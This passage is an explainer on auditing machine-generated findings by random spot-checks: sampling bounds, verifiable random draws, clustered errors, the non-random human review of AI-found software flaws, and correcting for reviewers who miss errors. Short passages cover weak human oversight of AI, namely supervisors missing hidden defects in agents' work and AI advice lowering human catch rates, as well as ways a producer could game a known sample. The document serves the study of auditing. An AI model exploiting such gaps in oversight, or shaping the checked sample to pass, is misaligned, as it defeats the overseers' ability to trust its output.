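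The switching rules also assume that the batches come from one continuing process. CQE Academy says that Z1.4 is unsuitable for processes that run irregularly, and irregular production is also a reason to stop reduced checking. A new version of the model is effectively a new process, so it is sensible to return to the normal rule with every update and use smaller samples only once the new version's own results justify them. ISO's new option of skipping some batches needs particular care, because a developer can change a model without telling its users, and the first bad batch might be one that nobody samples.

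### Mood's result on stable processes

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that, under certain conditions, sampling a batch reveals nothing about the rest of it. Suppose each finding has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the owner already knows this. Experts check 300 of the 10,000 findings. Whether they find no errors or ten, the owner should expect 97 errors among the other 9,700, just as a run of heads from a fair coin does not affect the next toss.

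A pass rule is useless in this situation. With 299 checks and no errors allowed, 95% of the lists fail, and the unchecked findings in the lists that pass are no more accurate than those in the lists that fail.

In Mood's analysis, what a clean sample implies about the unchecked part of a list depends on how much the number of errors varies from one list to the next. With independent errors at a constant rate of 1%, lists of 10,000 contain 100 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about ten. If the lists vary more than that, a clean sample suggests fewer errors in the unchecked part, because it probably came from one of the better lists. If they vary less, a clean sample suggests more errors there. In the extreme case, every list contains exactly 100 errors, so a clean sample leaves all 100 in the unchecked part, while a sample with ten errors leaves 90.

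The upper bound from the earlier sections still holds at the stated confidence for any list, however its errors arose. Mood's result concerns what to believe about one list when the machine's error rate is already known. The owner of a first list from a new machine doesn't know that rate, so a clean sample of 300 is informative. It makes high error rates implausible for the machine, and therefore for the findings that nobody checked. Once many lists have established the rate, another sample of 300 adds very little information, unless something has changed.

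### Deming's case for checking everything or nothing

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out W. Edwards Deming's argument, from his book *Out of the Crisis*, that if a process is stable, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none, rather than a sample. The choice depends on a break-even rate like the one behind the tolerable error rate described earlier. For a factory, this is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the final product if a bad part gets into it. Inspection loses money if the share of bad parts is below that rate and saves money if it is above.

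In one of Deming's examples, a manufacturer of television sets tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. Testing them wasted nearly $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 for a set with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

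The break-even error rate for the 10,000 findings was also 1%, because checking a finding takes 10 hours and an undetected error wastes 1,000. If the machine's error rate is a steady 0.5%, publishing without checks wastes 50,000 hours and checking everything takes 100,000. Checking half uses 75,000 hours, including those wasted on missed errors, which is worse than checking nothing. At a 2% error rate, publishing without checks wastes 200,000 hours, and a full check uses the fewest hours.

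Deming had not always been so dismissive of sampling. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, called an acceptance plan for a stream of batches as necessary to economic production as the product's specification. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, still called acceptance sampling important but added that it "does not build quality that is not already there". By then he was mainly criticizing management, which he held responsible for most defects because only management could change the system that produced them. The same criticism would apply to an AI developer who responds to failed lists by sampling more strictly without changing the model.

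Hald had in effect answered the all-or-nothing rule before *Out of the Crisis* appeared. He agreed that if a process always stayed at its normal, acceptable level, "all lots should be accepted without inspection". But every process eventually slips and produces bad batches until someone notices. Protecting against those requires sampling every batch, though a modest sample can be enough. With 299 checks and no errors allowed, a list from a machine that has slipped to an error rate of 2% fails 99.8% of the time.

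Supporters of Deming's rule accept part of this. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis, an inspection engineer writing in 1985, stressed that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and excludes any batch made while the process was out of control. Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming had hoped that better processes would eventually make such inspection unnecessary, but in several of the cases it remained necessary indefinitely.

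Some of the rule's other assumptions fit machine-written findings badly. Deming's manufacturer tests the finished product, so a bad part always shows up eventually, at a known cost, but a false theorem may go unnoticed for years. The rule also assumes that everything can be inspected, and the owner of the 10,000 findings may not have enough experts for that.

The biggest difference is that the owner of a new machine's findings does not know the machine's error rate, and so cannot tell whether it is above or below the break-even rate. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%. Publishing without checks then wastes 160,000 hours on average, and checking everything takes 100,000. Another option is for experts to check a sample of 300 findings, publish the list if at most two are wrong, and check the rest if more are. A list with 0.2% wrong passes this rule 98% of the time, and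 one with 3% wrong passes 0.6% of the time. The average total, including the sample and the occasional wrong decision, is about 63,000 hours.

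## Drawing the sample at random

Every bound and pass rule so far assumes that each possible set of 300 findings had the same chance of being checked. The owner has to draw the sample in a way that achieves this, and a buyer should be able to confirm it afterwards. For the 10,000 findings, the procedure could be:

1. Freeze the list and number the findings from 1 to 10,000.
2. Publish a fingerprint of the numbered file, along with the sample size, the pass rule and the formula that will select the sample.
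3. A few days later, generate a random starting number, called the *seed*, in public.
4. Feed the seed into the formula, draw 300 different numbers and publish them.
5. Check all 300 findings.

### From a frozen list to 300 numbers

The fingerprint comes from a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. The owner can therefore keep the findings private and still prove later that nobody altered them.

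Anthropic publishes fingerprints of individual software flaws, because the details would help attackers if released too early. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how outsiders can compare each fingerprint with the full report once the report is public. These fingerprints would not be enough for a random draw from everything the models found, because on 2 November 2026 Anthropic listed only 7,349 of them, compared with 37,966 candidate flaws. A draw also depends on when outsiders could first see each fingerprint, but the date listed beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier.

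Colorado audits its elections in much the same order. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties upload their lists of ballots, with hashes, by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. The state publishes the list of selected ballots by midnight, and local audit boards must examine every one. In 2025 the state used 20 dice, one for each digit, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

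A public lottery can replace the dice. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, described how the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, could choose ten committee members from about 100 volunteers. The organizers publish a numbered list of volunteers and name the future lottery draws that will supply the seed. A hash function then turns the winning numbers into one large number. The organizers divide it by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one gives the first person's position on the list. In Eastlake's example with 25 volunteers, the remainder is 16, so the first choice is volunteer 17. The organizers then remove that person from the list, compute a new hash and divide by 24.

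For the 10,000 findings, the divisors would be 10,000, then 9,999, and so on until the formula has selected 300. Each selected finding leaves the list, so none can come up twice. Anyone with the seed can repeat the calculation.

This sample is not quite uniform, because there are roughly 10^583 different sets of 300 findings and a 20-digit seed can produce at most 10^20 of them. This makes no detectable difference as long as the hash function is good and the owner fixed the list before anyone knew the seed. Eastlake considers a seed with about a trillion possible values sufficient for choosing the committee.

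### Why the producer must not know the selection

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 findings are wrong and the producer learns in advance which 300 the experts will check. About 15 of those 300 will be wrong. If the producer repairs them before the check, the sample will be clean and the owner will claim that at most 97 findings are wrong, although about 485 still are. This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example if a developer polishes the findings that experts are about to read.

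Election workers in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, did something similar during the recount of the 2004 presidential election. State law required the county to recount by hand a random sample of at least 3% of its more than 600,000 ballots, and to count all of them by hand if two samples showed discrepancies. According to the Associated Press's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004*, prosecutors said that workers met behind closed doors three days before the public recount to pick ballots that would match. Trickey (2007), in *Voters Win! Voters Win!*, reports that three workers testified that they had replaced precincts whose counts did not match. Observers at the public recount became suspicious when they saw long runs of votes for the same candidate.

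The special prosecutor did not claim this changed the election result, and the defence said presorting had been office practice for 20 years. A jury convicted two supervisors of negligent misconduct and acquitted them of wilful misconduct. The judge told them that the recount "was predetermined, it wasn't random" and sentenced them to 18 months in prison. They did not serve the sentence while they appealed. Election Law @ Moritz's *State v. Maiden* (2007) lists another trial scheduled for November 2007 and a news report from that month that the case ended in probation.

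An owner who chooses the seed can cheat without changing the findings. If the owner knows which 100 findings are wrong, about one seed in 21 gives a sample with no errors, so a few dozen attempts will probably be enough. With 500 known errors it takes about six million attempts, which a computer can make quickly. An owner who sees the seed before freezing the list can put correct findings in the positions that the formula will select. Publishing the fingerprint first and the seed afterwards prevents both kinds of cheating.

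### Findings that nobody can check

Some of the 300 findings may be impossible to check, for example because the data they rely on no longer exists. The owner counts these as errors, like the undecided findings discussed earlier, and recomputes the bound. Similarly, under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the American audit regulator PCAOB, auditors testing a company's controls should usually treat items they cannot examine as failures.

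If 297 sampled findings are correct and nobody can check the other three, those three count as errors, and the upper bound is 254 wrong findings. Dropping them and reporting 297 clean checks would give a bound of only 98.

Replacing an uncheckable finding with another random one can also make the list look better than it is. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 findings cannot be checked, all 200 are wrong, and the rest are correct. If uncheckable findings are replaced, every sample is clean and the owner always claims an error rate below 1%, although the true rate is 2%. If they count as errors instead, a typical sample has six errors and the upper bound on the error rate is about 4%.

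Eastlake allows replacements for volunteers who turn out to be ineligible. The organizers skip them and take the next person the formula selects, without renumbering the list, since renumbering could change every later selection. In a spot-check of findings, a blank line or an exact duplicate is ineligible if the agreed definition excludes it from the list, but a finding that is merely hard to check is still eligible.

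Experts don't need to spend months on an uncheckable finding if it can't affect the decision. Under the rule that allows two errors in 630 checks, a list with 628 correct findings and two unchecked ones passes even if both of those are wrong. The PCAOB applies the same reasoning to account balances, but also tells auditors to ask why they couldn't examine an item, since missing documents may point to a bigger problem.

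### Errors that are clustered or share a cause

The upper bound holds even when errors are linked. Suppose the machine misused one theorem in findings 4,001 to 4,100, so that all 100 are wrong, and made no other mistakes. The chance that 300 random checks miss them all is 4.7%, the same as if the 100 errors were unrelated and scattered across the list. Every set of 300 findings is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance depends only on how many findings are wrong.

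A draw that is only partly random can lose this guarantee. Auditors sometimes take every hundredth item after a random start, which the PCAOB accepts as a random-based method. Suppose the owner takes every 33rd finding this way, and the machine writes findings in groups of 33 and gets the last one in each group wrong. Then 3% of the list is wrong, but 32 of the 33 possible starting points give a sample with no errors. A uniform random sample would have about a one in 12,000 chance of containing no errors.

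Drawing whole groups and counting their members as separate checks is a more tempting mistake. Suppose the findings come from 1,000 documents, ten from each. Experts save time by checking all ten findings from a document once they have read it, so the owner draws 30 documents at random and the experts check all 300 findings in them. If the machine completely misread 50 of the 1,000 documents, 500 findings are wrong, but there is a 21% chance that the sample includes none of them. If the 300 findings were drawn separately, that chance would be about one in six million.

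The correct calculation treats this sample as 30 checks of documents. When all 30 are clean, up to 93 of the 1,000 documents could still contain errors, and all ten findings from each could be wrong. The upper bound is therefore 930 wrong findings, or 9.3%, whereas counting 300 checks would give 0.97%. The true error rate may be far lower if errors are spread thinly, but the owner would need further evidence to show that.

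*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied how language models answer questions about invented cities, films and scientists. One test had 300 model-question pairs, which fell into only 112 groups that each shared a question. Crayton properly calculated the margins of error by resampling whole groups, so that several answers to one question did not count as independent evidence.

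Shared causes also matter when someone extends the result to future findings. Suppose a software fault affects one list in ten, ruining a fifth of the findings on it, and the machine makes no other errors. After 300 clean checks of one list, the fault almost certainly did not affect that list. The next list still has a 10% chance of being affected, because the 300 checks together are only one observation of whether the fault occurred.

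### Classes too small for the sample to cover

If 50 of the 10,000 findings concern drug doses, they make up 0.5% of the list. A sample of 300 contains 1.5 of them on average, and there is a 22% chance that it contains none. Even if it contains one or two and they are correct, all the other dose findings could be wrong, since a clean sample allows for up to 97 wrong findings anywhere on the list.

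Enlarging the sample from the whole list would take a lot of extra checking, because it would need about 580 findings to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 50. Giving the class its own list and sample is better, as with the computer-checked papers. The PCAOB also lets auditors divide items into similar groups and sample each group.

In a small class, experts still have to check a large share of the findings. To show with 95% confidence that at most two of the 50 are wrong, they would have to check 31 and find no errors. It may then be simpler to check all 50, which takes 500 hours.

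An average can also hide a poor result in a fairly large class. By November 2026, outside security firms had rated the severity of 1,868 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Their ratings matched the model's exactly 88% of the time. The match rate was 96% (1,079 of 1,128) for flaws the model rated high, but only 56% (170 of 302) for those it rated critical. Someone deciding which critical flaws to repair first needs the 56% figure, because the overall 88% overstates agreement on those flaws.

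### What 6,376 reviewed flaws leave open

The 94.2% confirmation rate for Anthropic's candidate flaws comes from 6,376 reviews, about 21 times as many as the 300 in the example. But it gives no statistical guarantee about the other 31,590 candidates, because severe candidates had priority for review and the sample was therefore not random.

Figures from May 2026 show that reviewers had checked a much larger share of the severe candidates than of the rest. Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical, or 28%. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of all 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). That leaves about 150 reviews for the 16,817 less severe candidates, or fewer than 1%.

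It is hard to tell which way this skews the confirmation rate. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the severe candidates and, by subtraction, about 94% of the 150 others, so the less severe ones may be just as reliable. But it is unclear how those 150 were selected for review. Anthropic also counts candidates before any triage, so the unreviewed ones may include many that the company or its models had already judged doubtful. Help Net Security reports that the software company Echo warned that the reviewed candidates may have been the best ones.

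Without a random draw or some assumption about the unreviewed candidates, the review shows only that between 16% and 99% of all 37,966 candidates are real. The lower figure assumes that every unreviewed candidate is a false alarm, and the upper figure assumes that they are all real. Few people would believe the lower figure, but ruling it out requires knowing something about how the models work or how the firms chose candidates.

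A random draw of 300 from the 31,590 would narrow the range considerably:

| Confirmed as real among 300 random candidates | Highest share of false alarms among the unreviewed, at 95% confidence | Number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 312 |
| 282 (94%) | 8.8% | about 2,800 |
| 240 (80%) | 24% | about 7,600 |

In the middle row, the firms could add the 6,009 flaws they have already confirmed and claim that at least 34,800 of all the candidates, or about 92%, are real. The 300 reviews would increase the number they have done by less than 5%.

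Before drawing the sample, Anthropic would have to decide how to handle duplicates. In its confirmation rate, it counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the software's maintainers do not intend to fix it. That is reasonable for judging whether the model finds real flaws, but it overstates the number of new ones. In November the company lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported flaws duplicated its other findings.

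Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned an earlier confirmation rate of 91.4% because the ledger then had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed flaws. This comparison is weak evidence of false alarms, because maintainers can take months to fix a real flaw and Anthropic may withdraw an entry merely because someone edited its details. A random sample with a clear rule for duplicates would be a much better test.

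### The complaint about 198 reviews

Tom's Hardware objected that claims of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on just 198 manual reviews. That number would be enough if the reviewed reports were a uniform random sample. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, so the 95% interval for the agreement rate across all the reports would then be roughly 84% to 93%.

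But the reports were probably not a random sample. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic post that gave the figure, explains that another copy of the model first judged whether each bug was real and interesting. The company then sent "the highest severity bugs" to professional reviewers. The post was fairly careful about extrapolating, saying that Anthropic could not be certain how severe the unreviewed flaws were, and that there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones "if these results hold consistently".

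Later figures show how much the choice of flaws can affect agreement. Reviewers had assessed some of the real flaws that the model rated high or critical by May, and they agreed that 69% of these belonged in one of those two grades. In the November comparison, the figure was 96%. Newer models may explain part of the difference. But the November comparison covers only flaws in the ledger, which lists flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The company reports severe flaws first, so flaws that reviewers downgraded were probably less likely to be included.

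The complaint is stronger for critical flaws alone. If the model had rated 16% of the 198 reports critical, as in the November comparison, about 32 would have had that rating. If 18 of those ratings were upheld, the interval would run from roughly 38% to 74%, too wide to give a useful estimate of how many critical flaws there are. Maintainers can be stricter still because they know how people use their software. Help Net Security examined 27 published flaws. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers.

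### Hard cases and representative samples

Choosing difficult items on purpose can have the opposite effect, making a system look worse than it is. Crayton measured this for an automatic scorer that flags answers containing unsupported claims. One sample of 550 answers deliberately included many difficult ones. Another sample of 288 gave equal weight to six models and six prompt wordings.

The measure was *precision*, the share of flagged answers that contain an unsupported claim. For prompts that only asked the model to reconsider its answer, precision was .667 in the hard sample and .958 in the representative one. The higher figure is based on only 24 flagged answers, 23 of which contained an unsupported claim, and its 95% interval runs from .798 to .993. Across all prompts, precision rose from .681 in the hard sample to .870 in the representative one, and the share of unsupported claims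 that the scorer flagged rose from 66% to 97%.

The correct labels in this study came from another language model, not from people, so the figures measure agreement between two systems. They still show how much the choice of sample can change a result when the scorer stays the same. Crayton used the hard sample to find out how the scorer fails. It worked well for this purpose, turning up 110 mistakes compared with 22 in the representative sample.

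## Allowing for errors that the checkers miss

Every bound so far assumes that checkers recognise each error they examine. They miss some, so a sample that contains wrong findings can look clean. How much this weakens the claim depends on the *catch rate*, the probability that a checker who examines a wrong finding recognises it as wrong. Medical researchers call this the sensitivity of a test.

### The corrected bound

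If a share *p* of a long list is wrong and the catch rate is *s*, one random check turns up an error with probability *s* × *p*, because the finding has to be wrong and the checker has to notice. The chance that *n* checks turn up nothing is therefore (1 − *s* × *p*)^n. Setting this to 5%, as in the derivation of the rule of three, gives

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / *s*

This is the ordinary bound divided by the catch rate, or about 3/(*n* × *s*).

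| Catch rate | Upper bound after 300 clean checks | Most wrong findings possible on the list of 10,000 | Clean checks needed to show that at most 1% of a long list is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 97 | 299 |
| 90% | 1.10% | 108 | 332 |
| 50% | 1.99% | 197 | 598 |
| 20% | 4.97% | 495 | 1,497 |

The same division works when the checkers find errors in the sample. Two errors found in 300 checks give a bound of 2.08% if the checkers are perfect and 4.2% if they catch half of the errors.

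Missed errors also make a bad list more likely to pass. If experts catch only half the errors, a list with 1% wrong looks to them like one with 0.5% wrong. Under the rule that allows two errors in 630 checks, it passes 39% of the time instead of 4.9%. If they catch only 20%, it passes 87% of the time. Dividing the sample size by the catch rate restores the protection, so experts who catch half the errors need 1,260 checks.

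Even checking the whole list leaves some doubt. If *d* findings are wrong and the experts miss each one independently, they miss all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^d. If they check all 10,000 findings and find no errors, up to four could still be wrong at a catch rate *s* of 50%, and up to 13 at a catch rate of 20%.

When some errors are easier to spot than others, *s* is the average catch rate over the wrong findings on the list. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, likewise uses an average for tests of animals. The average depends on the list as well as the checker. Someone who notices every arithmetic slip but never a misused theorem catches 50% of errors if the two kinds are equally common, but only 10% if nine errors in ten are misused theorems.

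### When nobody knows the catch rate

For a given sample size, the chance of a clean sample depends only on the product of the error rate and the catch rate. All 300 checks come back clean 74% of the time if 0.1% of the list is wrong and the checker catches every error, or if 10% is wrong and the checker catches one error in a hundred. Further checks cannot distinguish these two cases. If the checker never notices an error, every sample is clean, regardless of its size or how many errors the list contains.

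A guarantee therefore needs evidence of a minimum catch rate. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2018), which covers samples with no errors, allows a correction for misjudged items only if the rates of misjudgment are "well understood or known". An owner without such evidence can report that the error rate multiplied by the catch rate is at most 1%. Readers can then divide 1% by the catch rate they believe to get an upper bound on the error rate.

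A very low catch rate is workable if it is known and many checks can be run. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit companies that sell access to language models, since a company could secretly substitute a cheaper model or overstate a customer's usage. Its example is a test that detects only 1% of bad responses and never flags a good one. If 10% of the responses are bad, each check has a 0.1% chance of exposing one, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Perfect checkers would need the same number to rule out an error rate of 0.1%.

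For an automatic test, 3,000 checks are a tiny fraction of the billions of requests that a large service may handle in a day. Experts who need ten hours per finding would take 30,000 hours to do that many checks, and would show only that less than 10% of the list is wrong. The number of checks needed also depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the test recognised 0.1% of bad responses instead, the auditor would need about 30,000 checks.

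### Correct findings marked as wrong

Checkers also make the opposite mistake. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that a checker marks a correct finding as wrong. (Medical papers usually give the specificity, which is 1 − *f*.) The share of checked findings that get marked as wrong is then, on average,

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

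*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose experts mark 9 of 300 sampled findings, or 3%, as wrong. If they catch 50% of wrong findings and mistakenly mark 1% of correct ones, the corrected estimate of the error rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or about 4.1%. About three of the nine marks are false alarms. The other six are real errors, and since the experts catch only half of all errors, the sample contains about 12 wrong findings.

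The formula fails if *s* equals *f*, because the checker is then as likely to mark a correct finding as a wrong one. It is also useless for a clean sample (one with no marks), where the same catch and false-alarm rates would give an estimate of −2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem for an AI grader that flagged nothing in one batch. The upper bound of 3/(*n* × *s*) remains valid for a clean sample, because false alarms only make such a sample less likely.

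When errors are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study of the test found a sensitivity of 94.1% and one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%. It would have been 5.7% with no false alarms among the 32, and negative with two.

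Their standard error of 3.7 percentage points is larger than the estimate itself. It comes from this formula for the variance, where *m* is the number of infected people in the earlier study and *r* the number of uninfected ones:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*p*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)²

The term for the catch rate contains *p*², which is tiny when errors are rare, while the term for false alarms contains (1 − *p*)², which is almost 1. In the HIV example, the false-alarm term accounts for four-fifths of the variance. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives a similar example, in which 1.5% of people tested positive. The 95% interval was 1.11% to 1.97% before allowing for test errors and 0.20% to 3.50% afterwards. Under most of the other methods compared, it was still possible that every positive was a false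 alarm.

False alarms can also make a pass rule reject good lists. Suppose experts wrongly mark 1% of correct findings as errors. A rule that checks 300 findings and allows no marks will then fail a perfect list 95% of the time. One remedy is to allow some marks, but this requires many more checks. Suppose the experts also catch 90% of errors, and the rule must, 95% of the time, pass a perfect list and, 95% of the time, stop a list in which 1% of findings are wrong. The rule then needs about 1,900 checks, with up to 26 marks allowed. Without false alarms, 332 checks would be enough.

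It usually takes less work to have a second expert examine only the findings that the first marks as wrong, and to count an error only if both agree. If each expert independently catches 90% of errors, the catch rate in the bound falls to 81%. The sample then needs 369 findings, plus a second check of the few marked as wrong.

### Surveys that certify freedom from disease

A country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease. Its vets can't test every animal, and the tests sometimes miss infected ones. The vets choose a *design prevalence*, the equivalent of the tolerable error rate, and test enough animals to be 95% confident that the true infection rate is below it.

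Most surveys used to assume a perfect test, an unlimited population or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, dropped both assumptions and released a program, FreeCalc, to do the arithmetic. For each number of infected animals that the sample could contain, their method multiplies the chance of drawing that number by the chance that the test would then produce the observed result. It then adds up the products.

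*Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* applies the formula to a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. Suppose inspectors swab 50 of them, and the swab test catches 80% of infections and gives no false alarms:

| Infected salamanders among the 50 | Chance of drawing that many | Chance that the test misses them all | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
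| 0 | 12.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 37.9% | 20% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The inspectors would find nothing 21% of the time, compared with 12% if the test were perfect. The same calculation gives the bounds for the list of 10,000 at the start of this section.

The full formula also includes false alarms. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that the formula gives the maximum number of positive tests at which vets can still claim a low infection rate. This cut-off is reliable only if the assumed false-alarm rate is accurate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm disease of pigs and people, warns that assuming too many false alarms sets the cut-off too high. Officials might then dismiss real infections as test errors and declare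 an infected region clean.

In many surveys, investigators avoid this by following up every positive result until they can confirm it or rule it out, which lets them treat false alarms as negligible, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. The American animal health agency APHIS recommends this during outbreaks, but its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* points out that the repeated tests miss more infected animals, so the sample size has to allow for a lower catch rate. With a procedure that catches 86% of infections, detecting infection in a herd with ten infected animals requires testing about 30% of the herd. That is the share of a list that perfect checkers needed to check to rule out ten wrong findings, about 26%, divided by 0.86.

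Vets have a big advantage over the owner of the 10,000 findings because laboratories can measure a test's catch rate on animals whose infection they have confirmed in other ways. The rate at which experts catch errors in machine-written findings is usually unknown.

### How many errors people catch

The closest evidence comes from scientific peer review. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Two kinds of training had little effect, and a Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

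The rate per error matters here because a finding with a single error gives a checker only one chance to reject it, whereas a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine. Experts paid to spend ten hours on each finding would probably do better than journal reviewers, but the study does not show how much better.

People also miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for forbidden items in artificial baggage scans. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with such an item fell from 50% to 1%. Specialists show the same effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common among the scans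 and 30% of the same cancers in ordinary clinical work.

People are also more likely to miss the rarer items within a category. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses in concentration.

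These figures may not carry over to proofs, because looking at a scan for a few seconds is very different from reading a proof for ten hours. But a checker who has just approved 200 findings in a row could well read the next one less suspiciously. A catch rate measured in a test where half the findings are wrong is therefore likely to be too high for a list where 1% are wrong.

AI assistance can lower the catch rate too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, including some on spotting deception and unsafe plans. Three workers answered each question, and the study used their most common answer.

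On questions that the AI model Claude Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups who saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short justification. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, lowered the figure from 36.2% to 21.8%. The help also made people more accurate where the model was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and an owner who looked only at that would have missed the harm.

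Shi and colleagues cannot show that they assigned workers to the conditions at random, so the help may not explain the whole difference. The workers were also not specialists. The result still suggests that experts should judge each sampled finding before they see any AI assessment of it.

The table applies these catch rates to a clean sample of 300. Only the mammographers were doing their normal job at a normal pace, so the bounds are just a rough guide to what an owner might face.

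| Checkers and task | Share of errors or targets caught | Upper bound after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| Game players, items above 1% frequency | 92% | 1.1% |
| Mammographers, cancers common | 88% | 1.1% |
| Mammographers, clinical work | 70% | 1.4% |
| Groups of three online workers, unaided | 36.7% | 2.7% |
| Journal reviewers, major errors | 29–33% | 3.0–3.5% |
| Game players, items below 0.15% frequency | 27% | 3.7% |
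| Groups of three online workers, with Sonnet's answers | 20.6% | 4.8% |

Checkers' confidence is a poor substitute for a measured catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

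### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The owner can estimate the catch rate, *s*, by planting known errors. Someone other than the checkers takes findings that experts have confirmed, alters each so that its conclusion is false, and mixes them with the 300 real ones. The estimate of *s* is the share of altered findings that the checkers mark as wrong. The altered findings do not count towards the 300, and the owner has to remove them afterwards so that nobody publishes one by mistake.

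The estimated catch rate is uncertain. If the checkers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, but the true rate could well be 80%. A simple way to keep 95% confidence overall is to split the 5% risk equally between the chance that the true catch rate is below its lower limit and the chance of an unlucky sample. The formula BETA.INV(0.025, 45, 6) gives a lower limit of 78% for the catch rate. At 97.5% confidence, 300 checks that find no errors would put the error rate at no more than 1.22% if the checkers were perfect. Dividing by 0.78 to allow for missed errors raises that bound to 1.6%.

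| Share of planted errors caught | Bound if this is exactly the catch rate | Bound with 200 planted errors | Bound with 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 12% |

Uncertainty about the catch rate raises the bound most when the catch rate is low. Planting more errors reduces this uncertainty, but each planted error takes ten hours to check, the same as a real finding. If an owner has time for 500 checks, the catch rate is 90%, and every real finding checked looks correct, then planting 200 errors among 300 real findings gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate, while planting 50 among 450 gives 1.0%.

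To estimate the error rate rather than set an upper bound on it, analysts can use simulation to account for uncertainty in the checkers' catch rate and false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redrew both rates 10,000 times and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula each time. Rogan and Gladen's own interval relies on the bell curve and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

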